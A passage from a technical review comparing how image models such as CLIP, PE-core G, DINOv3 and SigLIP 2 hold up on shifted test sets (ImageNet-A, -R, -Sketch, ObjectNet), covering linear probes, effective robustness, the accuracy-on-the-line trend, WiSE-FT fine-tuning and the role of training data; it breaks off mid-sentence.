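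In both families the larger model also receives larger images, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of model size and resolution. EVA-CLIP-18B gives a cleaner test of resolution because it has 224-pixel and 336-pixel versions with the same model size. The 336-pixel version scored 1.6 points higher on ImageNet-A and 1.4 higher on ObjectNet, while scores on ImageNet validation, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch rose or fell by less than half a point. Bolya and colleagues found a similar effect when they added a final 336-pixel stage to the training of a ViT-L/14 and shortened the earlier stages to keep total computation the same. ImageNet validation accuracy rose by 0.5 points, and average accuracy over six ImageNet-type tests, including the four covered in this report, rose by 1.4.

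Patch size matters for the same reason as image size. Djolonga and colleagues fitted linear probes to vision transformers of many sizes, all at 224 pixels. Two of these, B/32 and B/16, are nearly the same network, but B/32 divides the image into 49 patches and B/16 into 196. B/16 scored 4 points higher on ImageNet, 10 higher on ObjectNet and 21 higher on ImageNet-A. A small ImageNet-A object, an eighth of the image wide, is narrower than one B/32 patch but spans four patches in PE-core G, which has 14-pixel patches and a 448-pixel input.

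The best comparison for the effect of size alone is between the two largest networks in the same study, which Djolonga and colleagues trained on the same data. Going from 4 billion to 22 billion weights added 0.3 points on ImageNet, 2.2 on ImageNet-A and 2.8 on ObjectNet, and left ImageNet-R unchanged at 94.3%. This more than fivefold increase in size raised accuracy on ImageNet-A much less than the change of patch size had for a small network, though the larger networks also had less room to improve.

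### The same models with a linear probe

Zero-shot tests leave out models that have no text network, so *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared them with models that have one by fitting a linear probe to each. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are self-supervised models from Meta. During training, one copy of the network sees cropped or partly masked pictures and learns to match the output of a second copy, which sees more of each picture. The second copy's weights are a running average of the first's. The main DINOv3 model has about 7 billion weights, and its training pictures included ImageNet's, without the labels.

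The team trained each probe for ten passes over ImageNet's training photographs. For each network, they tried 30 combinations of settings, kept the classifier with the highest ImageNet validation accuracy, and ran it unchanged on the other test sets. They chose the input size so that every network received 1,024 patches.

| Model | Learned from | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
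|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | labelled images | 89.5 | 83.8 | 94.3 | – | 74.3 |
| PE-core G | images and text | 89.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 80.2 |
| SigLIP 2 (g) | images and text | 89.1 | 84.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 78.6 |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | images and text | 87.9 | 81.6 | 85.2 | 64.0 | 71.9 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 88.4 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 79.0 |
| Web-DINO | images only | 85.9 | 71.6 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
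| DINOv2 | images only | 87.3 | 81.7 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 66.4 |

DINOv3 improved on DINOv2 by about 1 point on ImageNet but by 5 on ImageNet-A, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch, 10 on ImageNet-R and nearly 13 on ObjectNet. It comes within about two points of PE-core G on all five tests, although it was trained without captions.

Siméoni and colleagues took the ViT-22B results from Djolonga and colleagues and warn that they aren't directly comparable. Djolonga and colleagues used 224-pixel images, which give 256 patches instead of 1,024. Extra resolution helps most on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, so the smaller input may partly explain why ViT-22B trails PE-core G by five points on ImageNet-A. Djolonga and colleagues also kept only the central 75% of each image on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and zooming in on the centre is known to help ImageNet-trained networks on these two sets.

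With a probe, PE-core G still scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ordinary ImageNet, but it scores the same on ImageNet-A, 9 points lower on ObjectNet and 17 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch. The next table shows how much each model's accuracy changes, in percentage points, when a probe replaces the zero-shot classifier.

| Model | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
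|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +9.2 | −1.9 | −4.7 | −2.8 | −3.8 |
| ViT-22B | +3.6 | −6.3 | −1.7 | – | −13.3 |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | +4.0 | −7.3 | −10.4 | −10.3 | −11.7 |
| SigLIP 2 (g) | +4.1 | −5.9 | −4.4 | −5.6 | −9.4 |
| PE-core G | +3.9 | −3.6 | −4.3 | −4.6 | −8.0 |

For every model, the probe raised accuracy on ImageNet and lowered it on every shifted set. Most of these models used different input sizes for the probe and the zero-shot test, but PE-core G ran at 448 pixels in both, so resolution can't explain its lower accuracy on the shifted sets.

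PE-core G loses accuracy because the probe is trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. Its weights are the ones that best separate the classes in those photographs, and they can depend on features that have little to do with the object. The zero-shot classifier's weights come from the text network, which was trained on captions for drawings and toys as well as photographs.

Suppose an image network turned each picture into two numbers between 0 and 1: s, how much the main shape looks like a lighthouse, and b, how much sea is visible. A zero-shot classifier might choose "lighthouse" over "castle" whenever s is above 0.5. A probe trained on photographs in which nearly every lighthouse stands by the sea might choose it whenever s + b is above 1. If a hazy photograph of a real lighthouse has s = 0.4 and b = 0.9, the zero-shot classifier gets it wrong, but the probe gets it right because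 s + b is 1.3. If an origami lighthouse on a desk has s = 0.8 and b = 0, the zero-shot classifier gets it right, but the probe gets it wrong because s + b is 0.8.

PE-core G's real embeddings contain 1,280 numbers, and none of them has such a simple meaning. Radford and colleagues asked whether CLIP's probe was exploiting correlations of this kind and had no confident answer. They fitted probes to CLIP with one labelled photograph per class, then two, four and so on up to 128, and finally with the whole training set. With more photographs, ImageNet accuracy rose, but CLIP's advantage over ordinary ImageNet models on the shifted sets shrank. With 16 photographs per class, the probe matched the zero-shot classifier on ImageNet but was already worse on the shifted sets. Fitting the probe to the full training set removed most of CLIP's advantage.

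Choosing the probe's settings by ImageNet validation accuracy also favours settings that work well on ImageNet. It slightly inflates the validation scores in the probe table, because the same 50,000 photographs were used both to choose the settings and to report the result.

*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) finds that fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet also makes CLIP models less robust on shifted sets, though they remain much more robust than networks trained only on ImageNet. The effect is a little different for models trained on labelled images. Djolonga and colleagues found that high-resolution fine-tuning improved their 4-billion-weight network over a probe by 1.6 points on ImageNet and 0.5 on ObjectNet.

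### Which ObjectNet classes count

Accuracy drops more on ObjectNet than on the other sets when a probe replaces zero-shot classification, and part of the reason may be the number of classes the model chooses from. Bolya and colleagues use only the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet for their main comparison, as do Djolonga and colleagues in their tests of shifted images. Siméoni and colleagues don't specify the classes in their description of the probe. If their probe chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it had many more possible wrong answers, and its 80.2% is a better result than it looks beside a zero-shot 88.2%.

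Zero-shot models can also take the whole test, since adding a class requires only its name. Bolya and colleagues tried this with seven models:

| Model | 113 shared classes | All 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 B | 73.6 | 59.1 |
| PE-core B | 71.9 | 58.3 |
| InternVL-C | 80.6 | 67.2 |
| SigLIP 2 L | 84.4 | 73.2 |
| PE-core L | 84.7 | 74.3 |
| SigLIP 2 (g) | 88.0 | 78.1 |
| PE-core G | 88.2 | 79.0 |

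Every model loses between 9 and 15 points when tested on the full set instead of the shared classes. InternVL-C, an open image-text model with 5.5 billion weights in its image network, loses 13.4. The full set adds 200 kinds of object and also gives the model more names to choose from, so the drop doesn't show which of these changes makes the test harder. PE-core G is 2.8 points above its ordinary ImageNet accuracy on the shared classes but 6.4 points below it on the full set.

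Bolya and colleagues argue that the usual 113-class version favors models that do especially well on ImageNet's classes. The full set also separates the leading models a little more, with PE-core G leading SigLIP 2 by 0.9 points, compared with 0.2 on the 113-class version.

### Encoders from 2026

Newer image networks are designed for a wider range of uses, such as estimating depth, reading documents and guiding robots. *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such network, built by a robotics team at the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. The network was trained to imitate three frozen networks, among them DINOv3 and PE-core G, using fewer than 100 million images, compared with 5.4 billion for PE-core. The team made two versions. IronViT-Softmax compares every image patch with every other, as ordinary vision transformers do, and IronViT-Hybrid replaces that step in 18 of its 27 layers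 with an approximation that needs less computation.

They tested both against publicly available networks with 300 to 420 million weights, running all the models themselves. C-RADIOv4 is another 2026 network that learned from several others. The results are zero-shot and do not include ObjectNet.

| Model | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-core L | 83.6 | 90.2 | 95.3 | 73.5 |
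| SigLIP 2 (So400M) | 83.8 | 85.6 | 95.8 | 76.0 |
| C-RADIOv4 (SO400M) | 81.1 | 80.9 | 94.6 | 68.9 |
| IronViT-Softmax | 83.3 | 82.0 | 94.1 | 71.2 |
| IronViT-Hybrid | 82.9 | 79.9 | 93.5 | 70.2 |

The two image-text models from 2025 beat both 2026 networks on every test. IronViT-Softmax is only 0.3 points behind PE-core L on ImageNet but 8 points behind on ImageNet-A. Its zero-shot classifier uses PE-core G's text network, yet it scores more than 10 points below PE-core G on ImageNet-A. The Hybrid version, which needs less compute, scores 0.4 points lower than IronViT-Softmax on ImageNet and 2.1 points lower on ImageNet-A. IronViT and C-RADIOv4 score slightly lower on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet. All five models score much higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, and much lower on ImageNet-Sketch.

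The PE-core L row also shows how much a score can change when another team repeats the test. Huang and colleagues got within about 0.1 points of Bolya and colleagues on ImageNet validation, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-A they got 90.2%, compared with Bolya and colleagues' 89.0%, a difference of about 90 photographs. A one-point gap between models on ImageNet-A therefore means little when the figures come from different papers.

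Google DeepMind's TIPSv2, from April 2026, has 1.1 billion weights in its image network. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *TIPSv2* that the model scores 80.7% on ImageNet zero-shot and 86.8% with a probe. Both scores are below PE-core G's, which they attribute to their focus on general-purpose ability. They evaluated the model on 20 datasets, but on none of the four shifted sets.

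## Comparing models with different ImageNet accuracy

Between CLIP in 2021 and PE-core G in 2025, zero-shot accuracy rose by about 16 points on ObjectNet and by 9 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A classifier that gets better at recognising chairs will usually recognise more overturned chairs too. Some of the ObjectNet gain would therefore be expected from any better classifier, and only the rest reflects better handling of odd positions.

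The gap between standard and shifted accuracy doesn't by itself measure robustness. Taori and colleagues imagine a model A that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and a model B that scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both tests, but its gap is 14 points and A's is 5. A small gap doesn't prove robustness either, since a model that guesses at random has no gap.

### Effective robustness

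Radford and colleagues got around this problem by comparing CLIP with a ResNet-101 that was equally accurate on ImageNet. Few models have such a twin, so Taori and colleagues used a trend line instead. They took 78 "standard" models, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes without extra data or any special method for robustness, and fitted a line to their accuracies on the standard and shifted tests. For a model with ImageNet accuracy x, the line gives the expected accuracy on the shifted set:

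β(x) = σ(a · logit x + b)

Here logit x is ln(x / (1 − x)), σ is the function that turns a logit back into an accuracy, and a and b are the slope and height of the line. The effective robustness of a model f is its actual score minus the expected one:

ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_ImageNet(f))

For ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the ImageNet accuracy in the formula is measured on the matched class subset. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.41, while going from 90% to 95%, which halves the number of errors, is a step of 0.75. Models fall closer to a straight line on this scale than on plain percentages.

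A real fit uses dozens of models, but two are enough for a rough one on ImageNet-R. On the 200 matched classes, Hendrycks and colleagues measured 92.1% on photographs and 36.1% on renditions for a ResNet-50, and 93.2% and 41.3% for a ResNet-152. The line through these two points has a ≈ 1.36 and b ≈ −3.90. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K scored 93.0% on photographs, for which the line predicts about 40% on renditions. It scored 37.2% on renditions, so its effective robustness is about −3 points, even though it beat the plain ResNet-50's 36.1%.

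The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 74.9% on the photographs. The line predicts 8% on renditions at that accuracy, but the model scored 31.4%, an effective robustness of about 23 points. This estimate extrapolates a long way from a line drawn through two points, but Taori and colleagues got a similar figure, 22.7 points, for another adversarially trained network. Yet the adversarially trained ResNet-50 recognises fewer renditions than the ordinary one does. For this reason Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is the accuracy under distribution shift of a model with some intervention minus that of the same model without it. Here it is 31.4 − 36.1, or −4.7 points. They count an intervention as useful only if both effective and relative robustness are positive.

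*ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for programs that forecast the paths of moving objects, also uses two scores, because a predictor that already performs poorly may not get much worse under a shift. One score compares each program with a very simple predictor, and the other compares it with a copy of itself trained on data without the shift.

Taori and colleagues found that few techniques available in 2020 improved effective robustness on natural shifts. Training on more data was the main exception, but it didn't help reliably. On ImageNetV2, networks pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of about 1.5 points, while a ResNet-101 pretrained on the 300 million images of JFT had −0.2. On ImageNet-R, the best model with extra data reached 29.1 points, though Taori and colleagues cautioned, as did the makers of ImageNet-R, that the extra data might contain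 renditions.

CLIP made the numbers much larger. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a CLIP model on about 193 million image-text pairs, including ImageNet's training photographs, after deleting the web images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch. The model scored 68.3% on ImageNet validation. A line that another group had fitted to models trained only on ImageNet predicts roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch at that accuracy. The CLIP model scored 44.8%, so

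ρ ≈ 44.8 − 14 ≈ 31 points.

The line predicts a score of −1.8 in logits for the model, and its actual score is −0.2. An ordinary network can't easily close that gap by becoming more accurate on ImageNet, since a ResNet-101, with about 76% on ImageNet, labels only about a quarter of the sketches correctly.

### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness makes sense only if ordinary models' accuracies on the standard and shifted test sets fall along a line, and older theory gave no reason to expect this. That theory sets an upper limit on how much a model's accuracy can differ between two kinds of data, and the limit grows as the data become more different. Two models with the same standard accuracy could therefore stay within the limit and still score very differently on the shifted set.

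In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from neural networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. The results below include some of their image tests. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training images | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
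| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set collected the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Later images, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, after pretraining on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras only | Cameras in other places | 0.536 | 63 |

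Training longer, changing the settings, or using a bigger or smaller sample of the same training set moved models along the line but not off it. Taori and colleagues had seen the same on ImageNetV2. When they cut ImageNet's training set by factors of 2 to 32, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. They also found a good fit for standard models on ObjectNet, with an r² of 0.95.

Under some shifts, accuracy on the original test data has no clear linear relationship with accuracy on the shifted data. Miller and colleagues trained models to spot tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals seen in training scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. When random noise was added to CIFAR-10 pictures, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44, though it rose to 0.93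 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why lines appear. Suppose the pictures of two classes are points in a space with d dimensions. Each class forms a round cloud of spread s, one centred on μ and the other on −μ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy

acc = Φ( θ·μ / (s‖θ‖) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Now let the data shift, so that the first cloud's centre moves to pμ + qΔ, with Δ a random direction, the other moves to the opposite point, and the spread becomes rs. The accuracy changes to

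acc′ = Φ( (p/r) · θ·μ / (s‖θ‖) + (q/(rs)) · θ·Δ / ‖θ‖ )

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any weights chosen without knowledge of it, so the last term is close to zero. What is left is

Φ⁻¹(acc′) ≈ (p/r) · Φ⁻¹(acc)

which is a straight line with the same slope for every linear classifier, good or bad. Φ⁻¹, the probit, stretches the scale much as the logit does.

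The argument assumes that Δ is independent of the models. Miller and colleagues point out that the relationship can become sharply nonlinear if someone who knows the models picks the shift, which is close to what a filter does. The argument also fails if the pretraining data contain information about Δ, in which case pretrained models can lie above the line. For example, pretraining on a web collection with many cartoons could put models above the line on ImageNet-R.

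### ImageNet-A and the top of the scale

The trend on ImageNet-A bends at the accuracy of the model used to filter its images, so Taori and colleagues fitted the parts below and above the bend separately. The upper part is so steep that a half-point error in a model's ImageNet accuracy shifts its expected ImageNet-A score by four points or more. An effective robustness of a few points on ImageNet-A therefore means little.

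The baseline has a different problem at high accuracies, where there are few ordinary models to fit it to. In Taori and colleagues' collection, no model trained on ImageNet alone scores above 85.4% on ImageNet. Zero-shot PE-core G is right at that limit, but its linear probe reaches 89.3%, so computing an expected score for the probe would mean extending the line beyond all the data that support it.

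### Fine-tuning on ImageNet

Radford and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning the whole network would lower CLIP's accuracy on the shifted datasets, as training a linear probe does. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) tested this on the largest CLIP model in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*.

| CLIP (ViT-L/14, 336 pixels) | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
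|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 77.7 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 |
| New last layer only | 85.2 | 76.1 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2 | 65.4 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 |
| Average of zero-shot and fine-tuned weights | 86.8 | 79.9 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 |

Fine-tuning the whole network raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 12 on ImageNet-A and 9 on ImageNet-R. Effective robustness fell by more than accuracy did, because the line predicts a higher shifted score for a model with 86% on ImageNet than for one with 77%. The exception was ImageNetV2, where accuracy rose from 70.5% to 76.8%. Its photographs imitate ImageNet's, so training on ImageNet helps there.

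The size of the loss depends on fine-tuning details that barely affect ImageNet accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model for ten passes over the training set at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The resulting models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points on the shifted sets. Developers usually choose settings by ImageNet accuracy alone, so they can lose robustness without noticing.

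The last row of the table shows their remedy, which they call WiSE-FT. If θ₀ are the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ the weights after fine-tuning, the new model uses

(1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

with α usually set to 0.5. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks gives a network no better than chance. It works here because fine-tuning started from the zero-shot weights, and accuracy stays high all the way along the straight path between θ₀ and θ₁. The averaged model beats both of its parents on every test in the table, including ImageNet validation itself. To see why the two might complement each other, Wortsman and colleagues studied the simpler case in which only the last layer is retrained. The zero-shot classifier was the more confident of the two on the shifted sets, and the retrained classifier was the more confident on ImageNet, so each tends to prevail where it is better.

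A model's effective robustness depends partly on what its developers did after pretraining. Comparing one developer's zero-shot model with another's fine-tuned one can reverse their order on the shifted sets, even if both learned equally well from the web.

### More than one reference set

The formula uses ImageNet accuracy as a measure of how well a model does on familiar data. This holds for a ResNet trained on ImageNet, but ImageNet's photographs and 1,000 classes are somewhat unfamiliar to a model trained on web images. Its ImageNet accuracy may therefore understate how good it is, in which case the formula predicts too low a score on the shifted test set.

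An incidental result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues gives an idea of the size of the effect. They trained one CLIP model on about 200 million image-text pairs from the web and another on the same pairs plus ImageNet's training photographs, which add less than 1% to the total. Adding the photographs raised ImageNet validation accuracy from 62.1% to 68.7%, but accuracy rose by only 0.3 points on ImageNet-R and fell by 0.8 points on ObjectNet. The two models perform almost equally on these shifted sets, but the one trained on ImageNet has lower effective robustness because its higher ImageNet accuracy raises its expected score.

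Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of reference set can determine which models look more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on 15 million captioned pictures from YFCC, a collection of Flickr images, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. They made a second reference test from YFCC by holding back pictures whose captions matched ImageNet class names. With either ImageNet or YFCC as the reference, the models trained on the other dataset looked more robust.

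Their solution is to use both reference sets at once. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on the web test set, the expected shifted accuracy is

β(x, y) = σ(w₁ · logit x + w₂ · logit y + b)

which describes a plane instead of a line. They fitted it to 107 models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million pairs from LAION, or on mixtures of the two. The middle columns give the average effective robustness, in points, of the models trained on LAION alone, and the last two show how well each method fits all 107 models.

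| Shifted set | ρ, ImageNet only | ρ, both references | R², ImageNet only | R², both references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.42 | −0.03 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 | 0.849 | 0.906 |

Shi and colleagues fitted their single-reference line to all 107 models, whereas Taori and colleagues used only standard ImageNet models. Shi's line therefore falls between the ImageNet-trained and web-pretrained models, and the ImageNet-trained models have an effective robustness of −9.45 points on ImageNet-R. The gap between the two groups there is about 19 points, and nearly all of it disappears when the second reference is added.

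Shi and colleagues then tested larger models that they had not used in the fit. With ImageNet as the only reference, OpenCLIP models trained on LAION had an effective robustness of 39.8 points on ImageNet-R and 38.9 points on ImageNet-Sketch. With both references, these figures fell to 7.5 and −1.3. The researchers conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no real advantage in effective robustness over standard classifiers.

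That conclusion depends on what one wants the measure to capture. The LAION test set comes from the same web collection as the training data, and that collection includes sketches and cartoons. If some of them are in the test set, controlling for accuracy on it also controls for the ability that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were meant to test. A value near zero then means that a model does about as well on sketches as its training data would lead one to expect, and CLIP could still recognise sketches better than a ResNet does.

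The method also needs a test set that matches each model's training data, so it can't be applied to OpenAI's CLIP or Google's JFT models, whose data are private. Shi and colleagues left out ImageNet-A because of the filtering. They are also unsure how to treat models such as those made with WiSE-FT, because it is unclear what counts as the training data of an averaged network.

### Doubts about the linear trend

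Work since 2024 has questioned the trend itself, mainly because of spurious correlations, which are patterns that help a model on familiar data but have nothing to do with the object. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to call any animal on green grass a cow, because the cows in its training pictures stood in pastures and the camels on sand.

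*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many shifted test sets preserve patterns such as cows standing on grass. A model that relies on grass will then do well on both the original and the shifted test, and accuracy on one will rise with accuracy on the other. On this view, the straight line suggests that the shifted test doesn't penalize reliance on such patterns. The objection probably applies less to ObjectNet, whose makers randomized room, rotation and viewpoint to break these links. Standard models still follow a line there, although their accuracy is far lower than on ordinary photographs. Random rooms are also a milder test than misleading backgrounds, such as a set in which every cow stands on sand.

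An average over a shifted test set can also hide groups of related examples on which the trend does not hold. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues find such groups in widely used benchmarks, using a search method called OODSelect. This could matter for ImageNet-R, which pools cartoons, origami, tattoos and toys into one score.

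Accuracy on shifted data can even fall as ordinary accuracy rises. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. They also prove that, for linear classifiers, the error on shifted data must be large under certain conditions on the noise and the features.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies provenance shift, in which the link between an example's source and its label changes between training and testing. It measures worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group of examples a model handles worst. Across five training runs that differed only in their random starting point, worst-group accuracy on familiar data was a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy on shifted data. The strength of the shift predicted it much better.

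The baseline problem also affects domain generalisation, where researchers train a model on several kinds of image and test it on a kind it has not seen. Recent methods start from networks pretrained on web-scale data. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) ask whether these methods' higher scores come from better methods or from the pretrained networks.

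## What in web-scale pretraining raises accuracy

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways. OpenAI trained it on about 300 times as many images, collected from the web, using a contrastive loss and captions instead of class labels. At test time, it classifies an image by matching it to short texts that describe the classes. Any of these differences could explain why CLIP does so much better on the shifted sets, so researchers have trained models that differ in only one or two respects.

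Some changes only move a model along the trend line, while others raise its effective robustness, and the experimental results differ for the two.

### Captions

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the effect of captions by training models with and without them on the same pictures. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so the team could look up the titles, descriptions and tags that the photographers had written. This gave them 463,622 ImageNet training photographs with both a class label and a caption, and 94% of the captions contain the class name.

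They trained one ResNet-50 on the captions with CLIP's contrastive loss and another as an ordinary classifier on the labels. The classifier was far more accurate, so they also trained classifiers on subsets of the photographs to compare the two methods at similar ImageNet accuracy.

| Training | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
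| Captions, all photographs | 31.5 | 3.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Captions, with OpenAI's text network | 38.3 | 3.1 | 15.5 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| Labels, 30% of photographs | 29.3 | 2.5 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Labels, 40% | 33.8 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels, 60% | 41.2 | 2.9 | 16.7 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| Labels, all | 48.7 | 3.8 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

On ImageNet and ImageNet-R, the caption model falls between the classifiers trained on 30% and 40% of the photographs. It is a little worse than both on ImageNet-Sketch and a little better on ObjectNet, so captions gave no consistent advantage. The model in the second row uses a frozen text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on all 400 million of CLIP's captions. Using this network raised accuracy, but the model still roughly follows the classifiers' trend.

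Most of these scores are very low, and a difference in robustness would be hard to see when a model recognises 3% of the sketches. Fang and colleagues therefore ran another experiment on YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr pictures that makes CLIP models more robust than ImageNet models. They used SimCLR, a self-supervised method, to train a vision transformer on the pictures alone. Then they searched the captions for the names of ImageNet's classes, labelled each picture whose caption contained exactly one class, and discarded the rest. This left 1.7 million labelled pictures, 11% of the set, on which they trained the network as a classifier.

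The resulting model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all 15 million pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The simpler model has no text network, yet its effective robustness is similar to CLIP's. Its labels still came from captions, but matching a few class names was enough to reach similar robustness.

The text prompts CLIP uses at test time don't explain its robustness either. The team tried more than a hundred combinations of templates, class names and synonyms, including templates made of random words. Some raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Replacing some of the answers with random guesses has the same effect. For example, if a model scores 60% on photographs and 40% on sketches, replacing half its answers with guesses lowers the scores to about 30% and 20%, which halves the gap.

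Fang and colleagues concluded that the training images account for almost all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions help mainly by making it easy to collect varied images without labelling them. But *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called it an open question whether the loss, the data or the captions make CLIP robust, and pointed out that these experiments had used models with low accuracy.

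### The contrastive loss

Training with a contrastive loss on ImageNet images does not make a model robust. Fang and colleagues tested SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, three self-supervised methods that learn by comparing altered copies of images, and found little or no effective robustness. The masked autoencoder, which instead learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, did better but remained far behind CLIP. Fang and colleagues could not explain why it outperformed the other three methods.

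*LeVLJEPA* (Kuhn, Serra and colleagues, 2026) compares three models trained with different losses on the same 92 million web image-text pairs, using the same image network, a ViT-B/16. Two use the losses of CLIP and SigLIP, which push an image away from the captions of other images. The third, LeVLJEPA, uses only matching pairs. It learns to predict each caption's embedding from its image and vice versa, and an extra term in the loss keeps the embeddings from all becoming alike.

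| Loss | ImageNet, zero-shot | ImageNet, linear probe | Objects on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47.3 | 65.8 | 77.3 |
| SigLIP | 50.8 | 66.3 | 78.4 |
| LeVLJEPA | 42.5 | 65.4 | 79.8 |

The choice of loss moved zero-shot accuracy by up to eight points but probe accuracy by less than one. The image networks were therefore about equally good, and the contrastive losses mainly improved the match between images and texts. The last column shows probe accuracy after the researchers cut objects out of their photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other classes. LeVLJEPA did slightly better than the others on these images. The researchers didn't report separate results for ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch or ObjectNet, so the effect of the loss on those sets is less certain.

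### The source of the images

If the images matter most, models trained on different parts of the web should differ in robustness. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) by training CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on six public datasets. They varied the number of images and the length of training to get a trend line for each dataset.

| Collection | Source | Pairs | Among the best on |
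|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 14.8 million | – |
| LAION | Web pages from Common Crawl | 15.5 million | ImageNet-R |
| CC-12M | Web pages | 9.6 million | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | Reddit | 11.9 million | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | Stock pictures | 15.5 million | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5.0 million | – |

No collection was the most robust on every set. The collections' contents may explain some of the differences. A random sample of Shutterstock's captions includes several vector drawings, which resemble sketches more than photographs do. RedCaps comes from 350 Reddit forums chosen because people post mostly photographs there, and many of those are probably snapshots of things at home, like those in ObjectNet. Wikipedia's carefully edited pictures did no better than less filtered ones. On ImageNetV2, all six collections gave the same line.

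When Nguyen and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, the models' trend line lay between the lines for the two collections, so mixing did not combine their strengths. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million pairs gave the same line as the equal mixture of 15 million, so doubling the data raised accuracy without raising effective robustness. An equal mixture of all six collections was less robust on each shifted set than the best single collection for that set.

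Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simple model of two classes of pictures and a linear classifier. The training data point in a direction θ, ordinary photographs in a direction θ₁ and sketches in a direction θ₂. The closer two directions are, the more the classifier learns from one kind of picture that helps with the other. Its accuracy on photographs is approximately

acc₁ = Φ( cos(θ₁, θ) · ρ₁ρ√(n/d) / ξ )

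where Φ is again the cumulative normal curve, n is the number of training images, d the number of dimensions, and ξ the randomness of the training method. ρ and ρ₁ say how free of noise the training and test pictures are. The formula for sketches is the same with θ₂ and ρ₂. After undoing Φ and dividing one formula by the other, n and ξ cancel, which leaves a line with slope

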